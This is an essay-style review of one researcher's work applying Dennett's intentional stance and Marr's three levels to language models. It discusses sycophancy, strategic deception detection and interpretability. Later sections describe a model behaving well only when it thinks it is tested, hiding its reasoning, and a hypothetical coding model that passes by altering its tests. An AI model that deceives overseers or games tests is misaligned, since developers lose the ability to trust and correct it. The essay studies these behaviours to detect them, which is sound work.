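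Two readers of *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* raised a different difficulty. One said that the stance is easy to justify, because even a thermometer wired to a lamp is "intentional about freezing temperatures". The other replied that this makes the stance less informative. People use one intentional stance for thermostats and another for humans, this reader argued, so nobody who says a thermostat wants the room at a certain temperature expects it to make long-term plans. They would need to learn a third stance for LLMs, and most of its predictive power would come from that learning. Dennett's rule of parsimony partly answers this, since it limits a system's beliefs to distinctions the system can make. A thermostat cannot tell a room from anything else, while an LLM can tell Balzac's wedding from his funeral. But the second reader is right that calling something an intentional system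 predicts little until people learn how that kind of system behaves.

Angelou also makes Dennett sound more like a behaviourist than he was. She writes that observable behaviour "is all there is to evaluate". Another reader objected that Dennett had criticised behaviourism at length and expected explanations of goals and beliefs to refer to internal states. Frankish takes a position between the two. He says that Dennett's view requires no particular internal structure, but that beliefs are still real patterns in what a system does, and an interpreter can be wrong about them. Dennett called this mild realism. On this reading, people who take the intentional stance still have good reason to study the model's internals.

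### Why she now mixes the stances

LLMs also fail in ways that make the intentional stance hard to apply. A reader compared their hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods they sometimes produce, to what Dennett called "shocking gaps" in understanding, and argued that the stance is much less useful in those cases. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) similarly argue that people should not treat agents built on LLMs as normal agents with coherent goals, because they inherit the hallucinations and unpredictability of the underlying models.

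Angelou replied to the reader by offering a draft of an updated paper. This is probably the forthcoming "Dennettian Stance and Large Language Models", which corresponds to the first chapter of her dissertation. The paper is about how the intentional and design stances work together, an idea she covered more briefly in her December 2025 essay *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things*.

She begins the new essay by admitting that she had never fully said what she was applying the intentional stance to. She now applies it to a single conversation, treating each chat as a separate subject without assuming that a lasting self connects them. She says she is modelling "the phenomenon of talking to the LLM", not the LLM as a person, and is mostly agnostic about whether LLMs have minds. This is more cautious than her 2024 essay, in which she said that people should treat LLMs as having minds. Treating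 each chat separately also answers part of the thermostat objection, because it removes one assumption people normally make about each other, and it fits Frankish's finding that an LLM could say Balzac married in Berdychiv in one chat and in Paris in another. It is less suited to models that keep memories between conversations.

In one of her examples, a user tells the model that it is an expert website designer and asks for five easy ways to improve their page. She mentions this prompt only in a footnote, as one that calls for the intentional stance, but the design stance applies too. From the intentional stance, the user addresses a designer and expects the model to act as one. It should work out that the user wants quick fixes and suggest changes like clearer headings before a complete rebuild. From the design stance, the prompt works because the model learned from text in which experts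 give advice, and later training rewarded answers that did what the user asked.

The two stances can also lead to different predictions. The prompt does not include the page, so a good human designer would ask to see it. If the model immediately lists five general tips instead, it is behaving more like a system trained to produce the kind of answer that usually follows such a request than like a designer.

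Angelou treats hallucination in the same way. From the intentional stance, a model that invents a book is like a person who has no good answer and doesn't want to admit it. From the design stance, the model gives a high probability to whatever most resembles its training data. Her made-up example is an introduction to AI alignment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, published by Oxford University Press. The book doesn't exist, but the citation is plausible because Yudkowsky is a well-known writer on alignment and Oxford publishes many introductions. The comparison with a bluffing person makes the failure less shocking, but the design stance better explains why the false answer takes this form.

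Angelou acknowledges that Dennett's readers do not usually mix his stances. She thinks LLMs require people to switch between them or sometimes combine them, and adapts a line from Kant to say so: "Intentions without mechanisms are empty, mechanisms without intentions are blind." However, her design-stance explanations include little about mechanisms, since they mostly concern how training produced a behaviour rather than how the network carries it out.

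### Sycophancy

Her main example is sycophancy, which she describes as a model systematically agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. The problem became widely known in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after public complaints. From the intentional stance, the model recognises the user's attitudes, infers what they would like and takes their side to keep the conversation pleasant. From the design stance, the problem comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on human ratings. People tend to give good ratings to answers that please them, so the training can reward pleasing them over telling the truth.

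The two explanations suggest different remedies. A user who thinks of the model as a flatterer may improve one conversation by hiding their own opinion, or by presenting their essay as a stranger's and asking what is wrong with it. A developer who blames the ratings can change what the raters reward, which could improve millions of conversations.

Sycophancy is also a problem for her decision to treat each chat as a separate subject. A model that agrees with one user may think the user is right. Showing that it agrees with everyone takes many conversations with users who hold opposite views. The habit therefore belongs to the model, and the design stance can better explain it. Her definition also leaves out some flattery. A user who asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend may get warm support for behaving badly, although neither the user nor the model has said anything false.

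### Tools and agents

Angelou does not think anyone needs to decide once and for all whether an LLM is a tool or an agent. She draws on the linguist George Lakoff, who argued that people often categorize things by their resemblance to a typical example rather than by a strict definition. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. An LLM may likewise be a good example of a tool in one chat and of an agent in another. "Tool", "agent" and "sycophant" are therefore not natural kinds, categories that, like gold, exist regardless of people's interests. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an earlier LessWrong summary of Dennett, also urged people to stop arguing about whether AI systems will "be agents".

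This is sensible advice about words, but she goes a little too far when she calls the stances "helpful labels" that people assign according to context. Before people give a model access to a bank account, they need to know whether it will keep pursuing a goal after someone tells it to stop, and that doesn't depend on whether they choose to call it an agent. Dennett's mild realism is more useful here, because on that view some descriptions of a system's goals fit what it does and others do not.

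### Deception

In February 2025, between the two essays, Angelou co-wrote *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, which uses the 2024 essay and the Martians to raise a problem for interpretability. Strategic deception means misleading someone as part of a plan. Anyone who calls a model strategically deceptive is taking the intentional stance, because they ascribe to the model beliefs about what people think and what will happen if they are misled. Interpretability researchers mostly describe the algorithms and representations inside the network instead. Angelou and her co-author argue that nobody yet knows how to get from one kind of description to the other.

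They do not count sycophancy as strategic deception. A strategic deceiver would act differently if its circumstances changed, for instance if it thought nobody was watching, but they think a purely sycophantic model lacks that flexibility. Researchers can test this distinction, but it is hard to reconcile with her later account, in which the sycophant infers what each user wants and adapts to it. A model can adapt to its users without planning to mislead them, so the test has to show what the model's behaviour depends on, not just that it varies.

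The paper also shows why Angelou had to go beyond the claim that behaviour is all there is to evaluate. A model that behaved well whenever it thought it was being tested would pass every behavioural test, so researchers would want to look inside it. They may sometimes find a single internal feature that matches the mental description, as they have for a model's refusal to answer. But deception might depend on the organisation of the whole network, leaving no single part to monitor. When a reader suggested that researchers could still make progress with detectors for particular states, Angelou replied that even if many states have a single counterpart in the network, there is no reason to expect that all the states that matter for safety do.

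## Three levels for explaining a language model

Angelou and her co-author saw the gap between mental descriptions and algorithms as an obstacle to building a deception detector. That gap is part of a wider problem. People explain LLMs by what users ask of them, by how training works, by circuits in the network and by the chips underneath, and it isn't obvious how these explanations fit together. Angelou addresses this in "Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition", the second chapter of her dissertation. She posted an abridged version on LessWrong in February 2025 and published the abstract in the proceedings of that summer's Cognitive Science Society conference. She first asks what kinds of explanation people would need to say they understand a system well enough to control it. She doesn't know, so she sorts the explanations researchers already have, using a scheme from the neuroscientist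 David Marr.

### Marr's cash register

Marr presented his three levels in *Vision* (1982). According to *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, he thought that neuroscientists who studied vision focused too much on neural circuitry and AI researchers too much on algorithms, and that both neglected the problem vision solves for an animal. Discovering a brain cell that fires only when a person sees their grandmother, for example, wouldn't explain how the brain recognises her.

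One of Marr's own examples was a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does, which is addition, and why. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) retells the example and explains that addition suits a shop because shoppers expect the same total whatever order the cashier rings up the goods in. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes. The machine might add decimal digits from the right and carry the one, or work in binary. The implementation level covers the gears or electronic circuits that carry out those steps. An engineer could replace the gears with a chip and keep the algorithm, and studying the gears would not show why shops add prices instead of multiplying them.

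### The levels in an LLM

At the computational level, Angelou lists three candidates for what an LLM does: modelling how meanings relate in text, producing text that follows instructions or suits users' preferences, and performing the particular task a user requests, such as writing code for a website. She doesn't choose between them. The first corresponds roughly to early training on text, the second to later training, and the third to the user's prompt. An LLM's task therefore depends partly on who is using it, unlike that of a cash register, which its maker settles in advance.

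At the algorithmic level, she distinguishes the algorithms that train the model from the trained model itself. People wrote the training algorithms and can read them. The trained model is an algorithm too, which turns a prompt into an answer, but nobody wrote it. Kelly similarly objects in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that calling LLMs pattern-matchers identifies the pressure that produced them but doesn't describe them.

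Angelou leaves open whether training and use need separate versions of the scheme, but they probably do. Training has its own algorithm and hardware, and its own task of finding numbers for the network that keep its prediction errors small. The trained model has another three levels. Separating the two makes it harder to assume that the trained model's goal is whatever training optimises.

She reserves the implementation level for hardware, such as processors, memory chips and disks. She doubts that hardware can explain much about a model's abilities, because there may be no sign of which arrangement of parts would produce a given ability. But it does explain some errors, because computers round most fractions and the rounding errors can build up. Her example of this is wrong. She says that a computer which stores a third as 0.333333343 and adds it three times gets 0.999999929, but the stored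 number is slightly more than a third, so the sum is slightly more than one before any further rounding.

A better example is computer addition. A computer adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can get slightly different totals depending on which two it adds first, although the order should not affect the total in Marr's shop. The processors that run LLMs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers even when developers have turned off deliberate randomness.

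### Where concepts live

Angelou's test question is where a model's concepts "live". One common answer is that they live in directions in the network, meaning patterns of activity across many artificial neurons. She thinks this is too much like pointing to the grandmother cell. She doesn't work through the question at all three levels, but the Golden Gate Bridge, which she and Lewis Smith mention in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, can serve as an example.

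At the computational level, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is an ability. The model can tell the bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge, recognise it from a description that leaves out its name, and say which city it is in. A model needs some such ability to predict text about San Francisco well. This explains why the model has the concept, but not where in the model the concept is represented.

At the algorithmic level, researchers have found a "feature", a pattern that becomes active when the text concerns the bridge. Angelou and Smith count it as algorithmic because it helps describe how the model works. It becomes an explanation once researchers know what activates the pattern and how later steps use it. They also need to explain why the concept doesn't have its own neuron. One neuron in an image network, for instance, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual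 hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so they pack several into the same neurons.

The most literal and least useful answer is at the implementation level, where the concept is in electrical charges in memory chips, probably spread over several machines. Loading the model onto different machines changes where all those charges are but doesn't change the concept.

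Even the algorithmic answer is less settled than talk of "the" bridge feature suggests. *The Story So Far* recounts that by 2024–25, different teams mapping the concepts in the same AI were getting different results. Angelou and Smith also suggest that a network might represent one fact in three slightly different ways and use different algorithms depending on the question's wording. A researcher who found one of these representations or algorithms might wrongly think there were no others.

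### Why the levels leak

Programmers call a simplification a leaky abstraction when the details it was meant to hide still matter. Angelou applies the term to Marr's scheme because the boundary between levels is usually "a choice that needs to be argued for". She adds that the scheme neither ranks the levels nor shows whether one reduces to another. Only the blurred boundaries are leaks, since the other two points are limits on what people can learn from the scheme. Marr did rank the levels, and thought the computational one was the most important for understanding a system that processes information.

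With some hesitation, Angelou places scaling laws at the computational level, because they describe the best trade-off between computing power, data and model size and set a limit on performance. But they describe how well a system will do with given resources, not what problem it solves, and computing power depends partly on hardware. She also treats an explanation of how a token (a word or part of a word) passes through the network's successive stages as computational, although it describes steps and so looks algorithmic.

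The clearest disagreement is over circuits, the groups of connected neurons that carry out particular jobs. Angelou puts them at the algorithmic level, and Ku and colleagues at the level of implementation:

| Level | Angelou | Ku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Candidate goals, behaviour in mental terms, next-token prediction, scaling laws | The training objective, comparison with ideal reasoning |
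| Algorithmic | Training algorithms, the trained model, circuits and features | Representations and processes inferred from behaviour |
| Implementation | Chips, memory, rounding errors | Artificial neurons, circuits and features |

Angelou is closer to Marr's wording, because an artificial neuron is a number that a program calculates, and the program can run on many kinds of chip. Ku and colleagues follow the analogy with neuroscience, in which neurons are the physical parts. But Angelou's scheme puts method and wiring on one level, even though two models might add numbers by the same method using quite different neurons, and Ku and colleagues' scheme has no obvious place for rounding errors. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks blur this boundary, so the disagreement supports Angelou's claim that people have to argue for where they draw it.

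### Methods for each level

Ku and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, first posted their paper in March 2025, a month after Angelou's post, under the title *Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models*. A journal version followed in 2026. Like her, they treat the levels as complementary and acknowledge that the boundaries between them are blurry. They focus on which experiments to run, whereas she asks what counts as an explanation.

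At the computational level, they begin with the training objective, because people wrote it and understand it. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where that shouldn't matter. GPT-4 showed this pattern when researchers asked it to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. GPT-4 is long out of date, but this is still a good example of a computational explanation, because it predicts a strange failure without anyone looking inside the model.

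The methods for the algorithmic level come from cognitive psychology. Researchers asked GPT-3 to judge how similar pairs of musical notes were. Its ratings fell as the notes got further apart but rose again at an octave, as people's do, and a spiral fits both sets of ratings. This fit does not establish that GPT-3 represents notes as a spiral, because it was trained on text that included a great deal about music and could have produced the same ratings without such a representation.

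The methods they assign to the implementation level can help settle such questions. In activation patching, researchers replace the activity at one place in the network with activity from another run and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that place helps cause the answer. Angelou describes a related method, in which researchers disable part of a network and see whether it loses an ability, and compares it with nineteenth-century work on brain damage.

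### A pragmatist proposal

Angelou ends with a "pragmatist proposal" inspired by the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience. The abstract doesn't explain it and the full paper is forthcoming, but her post shows the general idea. She recommends the three levels because they are the most useful way she knows to organise a chaotic field, not because LLMs divide neatly into three. Researchers should move between levels as their questions and findings change. Philosophers have defended this kind of pluralism more generally. The introduction to *Levels of Explanation* holds that explanations at several levels can coexist without conflict and serve different purposes.

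Suppose a coding model sometimes passes tests by altering them. Under Angelou's scheme, its developers shouldn't start by studying the chips. If they find a feature that is active whenever the model cheats, they have a description that still needs explaining. They should also ask whether training rewarded working code or merely passed tests. But they can't tell from the scheme which level to study first or when they have explained enough. They most need to know which level best serves alignment, a question Angelou lists as unresolved.

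Her opening question about control suggests a stricter rule, though she doesn't state it. If the purpose is control, a good explanation should let the developers work out what to change and predict the result. They could change the reward, disable a circuit or lock the test files, and then see which prediction comes true. Without a rule like this, "use whichever level is useful" is hard to get wrong, so it doesn't help much.

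*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper that also draws on the philosophy of cognitive neuroscience, has a more definite scheme for sorting explanations. It sorts them by level of organisation, mode of analysis, the period of time they cover and how widely they generalise. Including time is an improvement because it can separate how an ability arises during training from how it works afterwards. Angelou acknowledges that her own scheme doesn't explain how new abilities emerge.

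### Goals and the intentional stance

Marr's computational level describes a system's goal in the sense that a cash register's goal is to add up prices, which doesn't imply that the machine wants anything. Angelou connects this sense of "goal" with the one that involves wanting by placing Dennett's intentional stance at this level, as the main way to explain what a model is doing and what problem it is solving. Dennett also saw a similarity between his stance and Marr's computational level, since in both a person works out what a system ought to do, given its task, and uses that to predict what it will do.

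Dennett's stances don't match Marr's levels exactly, because the cash register has a computational description but no useful mental one. The design stance also overlaps with Marr's top level. For example, when Angelou later explained sycophancy by what human raters reward, she was answering Marr's question of why the system behaves as it does. The stances are strategies for prediction and the levels are kinds of question, so there is no reason to expect a one-to-one match.

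In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) notes that Marr's three levels leave out psychological descriptions, since Marr was mostly concerned with subsystems such as vision. He suggests that these descriptions may add further levels when people study a whole organism or system. He also uses Marr against the argument that LLMs cannot have beliefs because they "just" predict the next word. A complete account of the algorithm neither establishes nor rules out a mental description, just as an account of neurons doesn't rule out human beliefs. Shevlin thinks the lower levels, which describe how a system works, matter less for belief and desire than for pain.

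If working programs always pass the tests and broken ones always fail, developers cannot tell whether the coding model has learned to write working programs or to make tests pass. Listing these candidate goals at the computational level helps them find test cases where the goals would lead to different behaviour. For example, they could give the model a faulty test that correct code would fail, and see whether it reports the fault or writes bad code to pass.

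To evaluate a model's abilities, Ku and colleagues similarly recommend working out from its training which tasks should be hard for it, rather than collecting tasks that people find hard. Psychological methods can also reveal what a direct question misses. When asked whether women are poor managers, GPT-4 warned against stereotypes, but in a word-association test it often linked "Julia" with home and weddings and "Ben" with offices and salaries.

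### Looking inside for mental states

Finding a goal or belief inside the network requires a link between levels, which Marr's scheme doesn't supply. Angelou and Smith give the example of a chess program that compares moves by searching through possible continuations. It makes sense to say the program knows that one move is better than another, but no single part of the search contains that knowledge. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) goes further, arguing that current methods for finding beliefs and desires inside LLMs are too fragile, and that interpretability should be grounded in behaviour.

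But behavioural tests can miss strategic deception, so Angelou and Smith propose breaking deception into simpler abilities. These include a model's ability to represent the world, itself and its users, to pursue long-term goals, and to hide its reasoning. Researchers can study these abilities in existing models without waiting for a serious case of deception. If they cannot work out the mechanism behind an ability, they may still be able to train a classifier to detect when the model is using it.

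Such a classifier still depends on the mental level. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that testing a deception detector requires clear examples of models being honest and being strategically deceptive. Someone has to label those examples by judging what the model believed and wanted, and any mistakes they make will carry over to the detector.
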